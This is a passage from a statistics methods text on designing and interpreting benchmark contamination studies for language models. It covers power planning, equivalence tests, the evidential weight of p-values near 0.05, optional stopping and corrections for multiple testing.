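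A pilot estimate of the variation between runs is more often too low than too high, so studies based on it tend to be too small. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, used it to calculate the size of the main study, and drew fresh runs for that study. The target was 80 percent power for an equivalence test, which tests whether two methods differ by less than a set limit. The studies achieved 66 percent power for one limit and 60 percent for a stricter one. Part of the shortfall came from occasional bad runs that the pilots often missed. About 60 percent of the time, the ten pilot runs included none of the worst 5 percent of seeds.

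To remedy this, they replaced the pilot's variance with the upper end of its one-sided 80 percent confidence interval. Power rose to 80 and 78 percent, but the total resources required were about one and a half times as large. In the five-seed data set, this would raise the standard deviation from 0.76 to 1.18 points, and the number of pairs needed to detect a one-point effect from seven to about 13. Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because otherwise the size of the study depends on data that the test also uses.

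### Cheaper ways to gain precision

Training more models is the most expensive way to make a study more precise. A laboratory can often reduce *σ* instead.

Testing more items helps when much of the spread comes from models getting different items right by chance. Suppose the paired differences on 250 items have a variance of 4, half from this item-by-item variation and half from differences in overall performance between runs. Testing 1,000 items reduces the item-by-item part from 2 to 0.5, and the total from 4 to 2.5. By the simple formula, detecting a one-point effect then takes 20 pairs instead of 32.

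When the claim concerns only one fixed benchmark, the planning formula should also leave out the item-sampling term. Knopov and Shvai show the effect of including it, using SST-2, a set of 872 sentences from film reviews that a model labels positive or negative. All 25 models they examined labeled the same 82 percent of the sentences correctly, so total scores varied little. An equivalence study with a one-point limit needed five runs per method when the formula included only the spread between runs, and 20 when it also included the item-sampling term.

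Changing the scoring format can also reduce the number of runs needed. In the models trained by Madaan and colleagues, scoring MMLU by ranking the answer texts instead of choosing a letter lowered the standard deviation enough that detecting an effect of the same size would take almost seven times fewer runs. But the failed leak of science questions with lettered answers showed that a leak may not have the same effect in both formats.

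Many researchers recommend continuous scores, such as the probability a model gives to an answer, because accuracy ignores changes too small to flip an answer. Madaan and colleagues compare the two kinds of score by dividing each one's mean by its standard deviation across seeds. On ARC Challenge, this ratio overstates the advantage of the probability score because the mean includes the score that guessing would give. The mean probability was 0.268, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Subtracting the guessing score from each mean lowers the ratio from 46 to about 17 for accuracy and from 382 to about 26 for the probability score. On HellaSwag, the same adjustment reverses the order, giving about 390 for accuracy and about 230 for the probability score.

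A contamination study needs an estimate of the leak's effect divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which neither version of the ratio measures. A pilot with a heavy dose of leaked data can estimate this quantity for both accuracy and the continuous score. If it is larger for the continuous score, that score can show with fewer runs that the leak changed the model. A claim about the published score still has to use accuracy as the outcome.

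Starting both runs of a pair from the same pretrained checkpoint removes the differences that come from pretraining. Knopov and Shvai analyzed 125 BERT models, made by fine-tuning 25 pretrained versions with five seeds each. The pretrained version accounted for 38 percent of the variance on two tasks and 13 percent on a third. If the leak's effect does not depend on the checkpoint, sharing a checkpoint within each pair would reduce the number of runs needed by about the same percentages.

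When several checkpoints are available, giving each pair a different one supports a broader conclusion than using a single checkpoint for all pairs, and it saves about as much compute.

### What a nonsignificant result leaves open

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the effect is small or that the study was too small to detect it. Krishnamachari gives this warning about papers that claim a cheaper method performs as well as an expensive one, and it applies equally to the published null results for code models.

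A confidence interval helps to distinguish a null result that rules out a sizeable effect from one that is too imprecise to do so. In the ten-seed experiment, Opoku and Banahene also trained models on paraphrases of the test questions. Compared with related practice, this changed the advantage on the original wording by −0.2 points in SmolLM2 (p = 0.61) and −1.5 points in Qwen (p = 0.31). Neither change is significant, but SmolLM2's 95 percent interval runs from −0.9 to 0.5 points, which rules out a change of one point in either direction. Qwen's runs from −4.5 to 1.6, so a loss of four points remains possible. The SmolLM2 result is therefore informative about the wording advantage, although it does not show that the paraphrases left the score unchanged.

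Even three seeds can give an informative null result if the outcome varies little between them. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares two settings of a training method by their prediction loss. At two of three training budgets, the sign of the difference changed from seed to seed. The paper uses the intervals to state how large a benefit remains possible, at most 0.0049 at one budget and 0.0003 at another, so readers can judge whether an improvement of that size would matter to them.

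### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

An equivalence test turns this use of the interval into a formal decision. The researcher first chooses a margin, normally the smallest effect of interest. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least as large as the margin in one direction or the other. Rejecting it supports the claim that the effect is smaller than that. The usual method consists of two one-sided t-tests:

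1. Test the hypothesis that the leak raises the score by the margin or more. The test statistic is (estimate − margin)/standard error.
2. Test the hypothesis that the leak lowers the score by the margin or more. The test statistic is (estimate + margin)/standard error.
3. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject at the 0.05 level. The larger of the two p-values is the result.

The five-seed data set has an estimate of 0.92 points and a standard error of 0.34, with 4 degrees of freedom. It gives these results:

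| Margin | p-value for a rise of at least the margin | p-value for a fall of at least the margin | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.017 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 1 point | 0.41 | 0.002 | Not shown |

Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. The level is 90 percent because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5 percent error rate. Here the interval is 0.92 ± 2.132 × 0.34, or about 0.20 to 1.64 points, which fits between −2 and 2 but not between −1 and 1. A laboratory that had set a two-point margin could conclude that the leak's effect on this benchmark was too small to matter for its purposes. With a one-point margin, the same data would be inconclusive.

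An effect can pass an equivalence test without being zero. The 90 percent interval lies above zero, so the data suggest a small inflation, although the ordinary two-sided test gave p = 0.054. If only an increase would matter, the laboratory can drop the second test and report that the inflation is below 1.64 points with 95 percent confidence.

Showing that an effect is small can take more runs than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, 80 percent power requires about 8.56 × (*σ*/margin)² pairs, plus a small-sample correction. With the spread in the five-seed data and a one-point margin, that comes to seven pairs. If the leak adds half a point, the test needs about 16 pairs, because the estimates center closer to the margin. If the true effect is one point or more, no number of runs can properly establish equivalence.

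In the image-model comparison that Knopov and Shvai reanalyzed, each method had only two runs. The methods differed by 0.0056, which is inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave p = 0.33 and the 90 percent interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. In their simulations, a study this small had only about a 3 percent chance of establishing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. For 80 percent power, it would have needed about 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, or about 42 if the true difference was the one observed. These estimates are rough because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from four runs.

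Scores on some benchmarks vary too much between runs for a narrow margin to be practical. On RTE, a language-understanding task with 277 test items, the BERT models' scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. A one-point margin would require 636 runs per method, while a five-point margin would require 27.

An equivalence test can also give the wrong result if training occasionally fails. If the leak makes one run in 20 collapse, five contaminated runs will include no collapse about 77 percent of the time. The test may then indicate equivalence even though the average effect exceeds the margin. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend inspecting the individual scores and treating the frequency of failures as a separate result.

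### Null results from weak procedures

Some studies report contamination only if a result meets extra conditions, which reduces false alarms but can also reduce power to almost nothing. Opoku and Banahene audited five public models on 200 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC, comparing accuracy on the published wording and on rewordings. They reported contamination only if two intervals excluded zero. The first was for the difference in accuracy. The second also allowed for the rewordings being harder, using newly written control questions that no model could have seen. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met both conditions.

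To find out how informative those null results were, the researchers simulated 4,000 audits for each of several planted advantages. In each audit, they resampled the observed results and added an advantage for the published wording to randomly chosen questions. The table shows the share of audits that detected the advantage.

| Planted advantage | GSM8K, first interval only | GSM8K, both intervals | ARC, first interval only | ARC, both intervals |
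|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | Under 1% | 84% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% | 64% |

When there was no planted advantage, the full rule gave a false alarm in at most 0.4 percent of audits. But it would miss a ten-point advantage about nine times in ten or more, so a null result from it is almost no evidence against an advantage of that size. The first interval is much more informative, but it cannot distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty.

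The main weakness was the small number of control questions, 60 for GSM8K and 40 for ARC. The researchers have since designed a larger GSM8K audit and simulated it before running any models. With 800 benchmark questions and 300 controls, three of the five models would have less than 1 percent power to detect a ten-point advantage. With 900 controls, all five would have about 95 percent power or more.

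Adding more questions does not help if the outcome being measured does not capture the effect. In the follow-up ARC leak by Opoku and Banahene, the effect was 49 points on the published wording and 51 on rewordings that kept the same answer options. Even a very large audit based on the gap between the published and reworded questions would have found no sign of the leak.

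## Reading a p-value close to 0.05

In the five-seed data set, the contaminated models scored 0.92 points higher than their controls, and the paired t-test gave p = 0.054. With the same spread between pairs, a difference of 1.02 points would have given p = 0.04, and 0.88 points would have given p = 0.06. Only the 1.02-point difference would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the two differ by 0.14 points, which is one or two answers per model on a 1,000-item benchmark.

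### Significant in one model and not in another

Much wider gaps between p-values can also arise by chance. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warn against comparing two results by whether each is significant. Their example has estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Dividing these numbers by ten gives results that a contamination study could produce, in which a leak raises one model's score by 2.5 points (p = 0.012) and another's by 1.0 point (p = 0.32), each with a standard error of 1.0.

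These results are weak evidence that contamination inflates the first model's score more than the second's. The difference between the two effects is 1.5 points, with a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.4, which gives p = 0.29.

Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, applies the same arithmetic to p = 0.005 and p = 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second. The estimates behind them are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two independent studies of equal precision, they too differ by an amount that noise often produces. Showing that a leak affects one model, benchmark or dose more than another therefore requires testing the difference itself.

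### What a repeat of the study would find

Suppose a study's estimate has a p-value of exactly 0.05, the cutoff for significance, and the true inflation equals that estimate. If the laboratory repeated an identical study with new seeds, the new estimate would be as likely to be smaller as larger, so the repeat would be significant only about half the time. If the first study had given p = 0.005 and its estimate had also equaled the true inflation, a repeat would be significant at the 0.05 level about 80 percent of the time.

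Actual replication rates have been lower. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the 45 original results with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05, 11 (24 percent) were significant again, compared with 23 of the 47 (49 percent) with smaller p-values. Part of the gap may come from researchers who had adjusted their analyses until the p-value fell just below 0.05, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to such p-values being weak evidence.

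### How much evidence p = 0.05 can provide

Data are evidence for an effect only if they are more likely when the effect exists than when it doesn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the Bayes factor.

If the leak has no effect, 1 percent of studies will give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. If it has an effect, such p-values are not much more common. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) shows that they are most common when the true effect is about two standard errors, and even then they occur in only 3.7 percent of studies. If the true effect is four standard errors, they are rarer than with no effect, because most p-values are far smaller.

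From a p-value alone, Sellke and colleagues derive a limit on the Bayes factor:

1. If there is no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 everywhere.
2. If there is an effect, small p-values are more likely. One family of curves with this property has density *kp*^(*k*−1), where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller *k* means a stronger effect.
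3. For any observed *p* below 0.37, the density is highest when *k* = −1/ln *p*. This is the alternative that makes the data look most like evidence for an effect.
4. At that value, the odds against an effect are −*e* × *p* × ln *p*, where *e* is 2.718. No other curve in the family gives lower odds.

For p = 0.05, the result is 2.718 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.407. The data therefore favor an effect by at most 1/0.407, or about 2.5 to 1. For p = 0.005, the limit is about 14 to 1.

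The limit depends on three assumptions:

- The p-value is valid, with every value equally likely when there is no effect. A two-sided sign-flip test on five pairs can produce only 16 different p-values, so the limit is only approximate there. It fails if the laboratory picked the smallest of several p-values.
- The null hypothesis is precise, meaning that the effect is zero or very close to it. Within a quarter of a standard error is close enough, which is 0.085 points in the five-seed data. The formula does not apply to the question of whether an effect is positive or negative.
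- If there is an effect, p-values concentrate toward zero in a regular way. Below any cutoff, some share of the p-values lies in the lower half of the range, and that share must not shrink as the cutoff gets smaller. The limit holds for every alternative that meets this condition, including those outside the family of curves above.

Relaxing the third assumption to allow any set of effects symmetric around zero raises the limit for p = 0.05 to 3.4 to 1. Sellke and colleagues consider that class of alternatives much too large.

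A p-value near 0.05 is often weak evidence. Sellke and colleagues describe a simulated series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among trials with a p-value near 0.05, at least 23 percent involve a useless drug. The share is typically close to 50 percent, the same as before the trials, in which case the researchers have learned almost nothing. Among all trials with a p-value below 0.05, the minimum share is only 4.8 percent, so reporting a p-value of 0.049 as "p < 0.05" makes the result look much stronger than it is.

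### From a prior to a posterior

The Bayes factor measures how much the data should change a reader's opinion, but the final opinion also depends on the initial one. In the first section's example, a team planted a single copy of a benchmark's title page in the training data and obtained p = 0.04. Suppose that before the experiment, a reader gave this leak a 5 percent chance of changing the score.

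1. Convert the probability to odds: 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.
2. Multiply by the largest Bayes factor that p = 0.04 allows, which is 2.86. The result is 0.15.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.15/1.15 = 0.13.

After a significant result, the reader should think there is at most a 13 percent chance that the title page changed the score. A reader who was 90 percent sure before the result that the other team's hundred copies of every question and answer had changed the score would be at most 96 percent sure after it.

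| p-value | Largest odds for an effect | Highest probability, starting from 5% | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.8 to 1 | 9% | 65% |
| 0.06 | 2.2 to 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 to 1 | 11% | 71% |
| 0.04 | 2.9 to 1 | 13% | 74% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 to 1 | 16% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 to 1 | 30% | 89% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 to 1 | 42% | 93% |

Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, objects that such calculations put a large share of the prior probability on an effect of exactly zero. When the prior is spread over a range of effects instead, the Bayesian answer agrees with the significance test. Whether the objection applies depends on what leaked. A leaked title page may well have no effect on the score, so it is reasonable to put substantial prior probability on zero. A hundred leaked copies of the answers almost certainly have some effect, so it is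 more useful to estimate the size of the inflation, and the confidence interval does that better than either calculation.

### The dispute over the threshold

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement of six principles on p-values says that a p-value near 0.05 by itself "offers only weak evidence". Wasserstein and Lazar report in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that the drafters debated the issues behind that sentence at some length. According to the statement, researchers should not base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and they should disclose every analysis they ran and every decision about data collection. The statement acknowledges that practical decisions often require a yes or a no. It proposes no replacement for 0.05, and statisticians still disagree about whether there should be one.

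One position is to keep 0.05 as an error rate fixed in advance, which limits false positives and requires no prior. Machete defends p-values on these grounds, as tools for controlling errors rather than comparing hypotheses. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) calls significance tests important tools that researchers should not abandon, provided they are properly applied and interpreted. It adds that thresholds help when someone has to act.

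Even with a 5 percent error rate, much more than 5 percent of significant results can be false. Suppose researchers test 1,100 kinds of leak, of which 100 have an effect, and detect all 100. About 50 of the 1,000 harmless leaks will also produce significant results, so about a third of the 150 significant results are false. With lower power, that share would be higher.

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, use this calculation to argue for a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They would call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". In the example, the new threshold would cut the false share from a third to about 5 percent, but keeping 80 percent power takes about 70 percent more data. With the spread in the five-seed data set, detecting a one-point inflation would take 12 pairs instead of seven, and a sign-flip test could not reach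 0.005 with fewer than nine pairs. Benjamin and colleagues expect researchers to make up for the extra work by wasting less of it on false findings.

Lakens and colleagues agree that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but they doubt the rest of the argument. The example's prior odds of 1 to 10 come from an analysis of 73 psychology studies, and nobody has good figures for other fields. Larger original studies would also leave less money for replications. The difference in replication rates that Benjamin and colleagues cite as support has a p-value of 0.015, which would be only suggestive under their own proposal. The conclusion would also depend on the order of the studies. If two studies of the same leak give p = 0.003 and then p = 0.03, the second confirms a discovery, but in the opposite order the same results count as a failed replication.

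Lakens and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and justify a threshold for each study before collecting data, by weighing the harm a false positive would do against the harm of a false negative. They also want to drop the label "statistically significant". A laboratory deciding whether to spend another day checking a benchmark might accept 0.10, because a false positive would do little harm. It might require 0.005 before publicly withdrawing a leaderboard. Benjamin and colleagues reply that readers benefit from a consistent standard within a field. Case-by-case thresholds are also open to abuse, since a laboratory that hasn't registered its choice can find a justification for 0.10 after seeing p = 0.08.

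McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, go further and reject thresholds altogether. They would treat p-values as one piece of evidence among several, along with earlier findings, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the design, and real-world costs and benefits. In a contamination study, the relevant evidence includes the contamination dose, whether the model learned the leaked items, and whether the control runs matched in everything else. Someone still has to decide whether to trust the benchmark, however, and Benjamin and colleagues note that statisticians have not agreed on what should replace the test. For contamination, a partial answer is to base the decision on the size of the score inflation. An interval for the inflation that lies wholly above or below the smallest effect of interest is a better basis for that decision than a p-value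 on either side of 0.05.

A single contamination study can combine these positions. The laboratory can fix and justify a threshold before training, which limits false alarms and prevents it from changing the threshold later. It can then report the exact p-value and the interval, and treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as the same evidence.

### Why significant effects from small studies are exaggerated

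As the Qwen example showed, an imprecise study reaches significance only when its estimate is large. If the true inflation is small, this happens mainly when chance has pushed the estimate up, so the significant estimates are too high on average, even though the estimates as a whole are not. The following figures assume that the estimates follow a bell curve with a known standard error, and use a two-sided threshold of 0.05.

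| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average size of a significant estimate, relative to the true effect | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 2.0 | 52% | 1.4 times | Under 0.1% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | Under 0.1% |

If a leak adds half a point to a model's score and the study's standard error is also half a point, the significant estimates will average about 1.25 points. A reader who sees only published significant results will therefore overestimate the effect of contamination. McShane and colleagues add that a rule favoring significant results makes the problem worse by encouraging researchers to run many small, noisy studies instead of a few good ones.

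A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes significant estimates exaggerate the effect more. When the true effect is one standard error, the average significant estimate is 2.5 times the true effect at a threshold of 0.05 and 3.2 times at 0.005. The bias disappears only if researchers report all their estimates, significant or not.

### When the first run is the highest

Selecting among runs has a similar effect. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 science questions to StableLM-2 and found that this raised accuracy by 23.8 points on rewordings that changed both the question and the answer options. They then repeated the experiment with three more training seeds, using the same leaked questions and training records. All four results are differences in differences.

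| Run | Published wording | Question and options reworded |
|---|---|---|
| First, planned run | +0.490 | +0.238 |
| Second | +0.460 | +0.179 |
| Third | +0.500 | +0.204 |
| Fourth | +0.480 | +0.195 |
| Mean | +0.483 | +0.204 |

The first of the four runs gave the highest result on the rewordings. Opoku and Banahene had fixed its seed beforehand, so they did not pick it for its result. Any one of four equivalent runs has a one-in-four chance of being the highest, and the third run gave a higher result than the first on the published wording. Opoku and Banahene now describe the effect as about 20 points, with a range of 18 to 24, and still list +0.238 as the result of the planned run.

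If a laboratory trains four models and publishes only the best, the published score will be, on average, about one standard deviation above the true mean. Single runs at the laboratory in the first section had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If it compared the best of four contaminated models with the average control, it would find about one point of inflation on average, even if the leak had no effect.

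Opoku and Banahene had forbidden extra seeds in their earlier plans so that no one could repeat an experiment until it gave a convenient answer. They openly overrode that rule after committing to report all the new runs. The rule had also prevented honest replication, and they now recommend stating in advance how many seeds a study will use and reporting every one.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

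A laboratory with p = 0.054 after five pairs may want to train a sixth. In the five-seed data set, any sixth difference between 0.13 and 3.67 points would bring the p-value below 0.05. Even if the leak had no effect, a new difference would fall in that range about 43 percent of the time, assuming the standard deviation of 0.76 points is correct.

This is called optional stopping. It increases false positives because each additional test is another opportunity for the p-value to fall below the threshold by chance, and the laboratory stops as soon as it does. Suppose the leak has no effect and the laboratory tests at 0.05 after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 pairs. The chance of at least one significant result is 5 percent after the first test, then 8, 11, 13 and 14 percent after the next four. It grows by less than 5 points each time because the tests share most of their data. If the laboratory kept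 adding pairs and testing without limit, it would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

These percentages assume equally spaced tests and a known spread, so the rate for a few runs will differ somewhat. A laboratory can find its own rate by simulating studies with no effect and applying its stopping rule to each.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs before training and test once. If that would take too much compute, a sequential design allows early tests with stricter thresholds. For five tests, Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses a threshold of about 0.016 each time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design makes it very hard to stop early, with thresholds of about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. Both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. Pocock's design can save more runs when the effect is large, while O'Brien and Fleming's leaves the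 final test almost as powerful as a single test at 0.05. These thresholds assume a known spread, so a study with few pairs should check them by simulation. An estimate from a study that stopped early still tends to be too high, because the laboratory stopped when the estimate was large.

Whichever design a laboratory uses, it should report every run in training order, including failed runs and any added later, and explain why it stopped training more. If it has already added seeds without a plan, reporting them doesn't make the p-value valid, but it lets readers see how the result developed. The laboratory can get a valid p-value by training a new set of runs, with the number fixed beforehand, and leaving the old runs out of the test.

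### Wording for results at 0.03, 0.054 and 0.08

Each example below assumes a two-sided paired t-test at 0.05 on five pairs of runs, with both the test and the number of pairs chosen in advance. All the examples use the standard error from the five-seed data set, and the middle one is the actual result from that data set.

For a result with p = 0.03, a report could say, "The contaminated models scored 1.12 points higher than their controls (95% interval 0.18 to 2.06, p = 0.03). The p-value is below our threshold of 0.05, which is modest evidence that the leak raised the score on this benchmark, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Because the study was small, the true increase may well be lower than our estimate."

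A result with p = 0.054 could be reported like this: "The contaminated models scored 0.92 points higher than their controls (95% interval −0.02 to 1.86, p = 0.054). The p-value is above our threshold of 0.05. The data are compatible with no inflation and with inflation of almost two points, so we cannot say whether the leak matters for this benchmark."

A result with p = 0.08 could be reported like this: "The contaminated models scored 0.79 points higher than their controls (95% interval −0.15 to 1.74, p = 0.08), which is not significant at our threshold of 0.05. This is weak evidence of some inflation, and the study was too small to rule out either no effect or an increase of more than 1.5 points."

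The three descriptions are similar because the evidence is similar, with largest possible odds of 3.5, 2.3 and 1.8 to 1. Phrases such as "approaching significance" would be misleading in any of them, since more runs could move a p-value of 0.054 in either direction. "The leak had no effect" would be wrong for the last two. If the three results came from three different models, it would also be wrong to write that contamination inflated only the first model's score, because the largest and smallest estimates differ by 0.33 points and the standard error of that difference is 0.48.

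## Testing many benchmarks, settings and metrics at once

The calculations so far assume one planned test, but contamination studies usually run more than one. Suppose a laboratory plants four forms of leak, tests each on three benchmarks, and measures both accuracy and answer probability, for a total of 24 tests. If the leaks have no effect and the tests are independent, each test has a 5 percent chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. Repeating everything with a second model size makes 48 tests and raises that chance to 91 percent.

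Krishnamachari warns that researchers who choose the metric, cutoff or subset after seeing the data have in effect run many more tests than they report. The choice of metric can change the result a great deal. In one seed of the injection study by Shihab and colleagues, the estimated effect of leaking answers alone was 0.10 on the measure they used for every condition, but −0.83 on the measure that had looked best for that condition in calibration. They based their comparison of the leaks on the common measure.

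### When the tests are correlated

Accuracy and answer probability come from the same models, so they tend to rise and fall together. The average number of false positives is still 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, but they are more likely to occur together. If the two metrics always agreed, the 24 tests would amount to 12. The chance of at least one false positive would fall to 46 percent, but each one would appear in both metrics, and the second result would look like confirmation of the first.

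A shared control group has a similar effect. If the control runs happen to score low, all four forms of leak will seem to inflate the score. With equal numbers of runs and equal spreads, any two of the four comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 16 percent, compared with 19 percent if they were independent.

When runs share seeds, the sign-flip test can account for these correlations. The laboratory picks a set of seeds, flips the signs of all the differences from those seeds, and records the largest absolute t statistic among the 24 tests. It repeats this for every possible set of seeds. A test's corrected p-value is the share of sets for which that largest value is at least as large as the test's own observed absolute t.

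### Three corrections on one list

Suppose we test four forms of leak on two benchmarks and get the eight invented p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. The other columns show the threshold that each correction sets.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
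| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.760 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Significant results | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight, which gives a threshold of 0.00625. Only the smallest p-value passes. Multiplying each p-value by eight and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same result. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among the tests, to 5 percent. This limit holds however the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

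Holm's method limits the same error rate but is less strict:

1. Sort the p-values.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one above its threshold. That result and all later ones are not significant.

Here 0.004 and 0.007 pass, and the method stops at 0.012. To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose that three of the eight leaks have no effect. When Holm's method reaches the first of those three, it has passed at most five others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of their three p-values is that small is at most 5 percent. Holm's method finds everything that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so it is the better choice for a list of p-values.

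The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works from the other end:

1. Sort the p-values.
2. Give each one a threshold equal to its rank times 0.05/8.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Call that result and every smaller p-value significant.

The highest such rank is 5, where 0.030 is below 0.03125. All five results through rank 5 count as significant, including 0.026, which is above its own threshold. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected proportion of false discoveries among all discoveries. A rate of 5 percent is an average over repeated studies, not the chance that any particular one of the five results is false. A p-value of 0.030 is still much weaker evidence than one of 0.004.

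This guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for every kind of correlation, because it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7. None of the eight results would pass it.

The choice of correction can determine whether any result remains significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between measures of language models. One new measure had six correlations with existing benchmarks, three of which were significant without correction. All three remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none did under Holm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared corrections on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni, while Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects but with much lower precision. Holm is suitable when someone will act on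 each result, for example by withdrawing a benchmark score, while Benjamini-Hochberg is suitable for choosing which models or leaks to examine further.

Correcting for multiple tests requires more runs. The simple planning formula gives nearly twice as many pairs for 80 percent power at a threshold of 0.05/24 as at 0.05. A two-sided sign-flip test needs at least ten pairs to reach the stricter threshold.

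### Which tests belong to the family

A correction applies to a family of tests, and its strictness depends on the size of the family. A useful rule is to group the tests that could each have led to the same claim. If a laboratory would announce that "contamination inflates scores" after a significant result on any of 24 tests, all 24 are one family. If it makes a separate claim about each benchmark, the eight tests for each benchmark can be a family, but then the 5 percent limit applies to each benchmark, not to the whole paper.

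The laboratory should write down the list of tests before training, including the metric and direction of each test and the correction for multiple testing. It can also name one primary test and treat the rest as secondary. Shihab and colleagues named one primary detection measure for each setting and applied a Holm correction to the others.

There is a good case for leaving a single primary hypothesis uncorrected. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent however many other tests the laboratory runs, because the laboratory chose it in advance. If it were corrected, the result would depend on unrelated work, so the same ten scores could be significant in a paper on one leak but not in a paper on four. Laboratories could avoid the correction by splitting a study into several papers, and those that did not would miss more real effects.

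This argument applies only if the hypothesis really was the only one and was fixed in advance. Without a dated plan, a reader cannot distinguish a primary test from the best of 24. The exemption also ends when the primary test fails and the researchers turn to another result. In the four-mixture experiment by Opoku and Banahene, the originally planned model was the small Qwen, where the exact leak gave p = 0.14. The significant result, p = 0.010, came from SmolLM2, which they had added as a replication. Two kinds of leak in two models make four tests. Holm's correction for all four raises 0.010 to 0.040, so the result remains significant even if they are treated as one family.

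### Cases in which correction changed the reading

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties. The paper compared 12 models' scores on the original problems and on rephrased ones to look for contamination. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with an interval of plus or minus 3.6 points. That interval spans two standard errors on each side, so the p-value is about 0.026. If none of the 12 models had an advantage and the tests were independent, at least one model would show a result this extreme in 27 percent of such studies. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests raises the p-value to 0.32, and the gap would have had to be about 5.2 points to be significant at the 5 percent level after correction.

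Balunović and colleagues report that the deviation is not significant after correction, but still suggest that o1-mini may do slightly worse in practice than on the benchmark. The interval is consistent with that, but the comparison gives little reason to single out o1-mini. They also note that the effect would not change the model's rank, which matters more to someone using the benchmark than either p-value.

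Opoku and Banahene's audit of five public models had a similar isolated result. Phi-3-mini was more confident on the published wording of ARC questions (p = 0.017), but this was one of ten such tests, one for each pairing of model and benchmark, and the other nine p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. The result is not significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, both of which set a threshold of 0.005 for the smallest of ten p-values. Among ten independent tests with no effect, the smallest p-value is 0.017 or lower about 16 percent of the time.

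Their plan had not specified a correction, which they disclose. In their simulations, the uncorrected rule could make a false claim in up to 1.7 percent of audits for each model, which could add up to 8.5 percent across five models. For their planned larger audit, they fixed a Bonferroni correction across the five models in advance.

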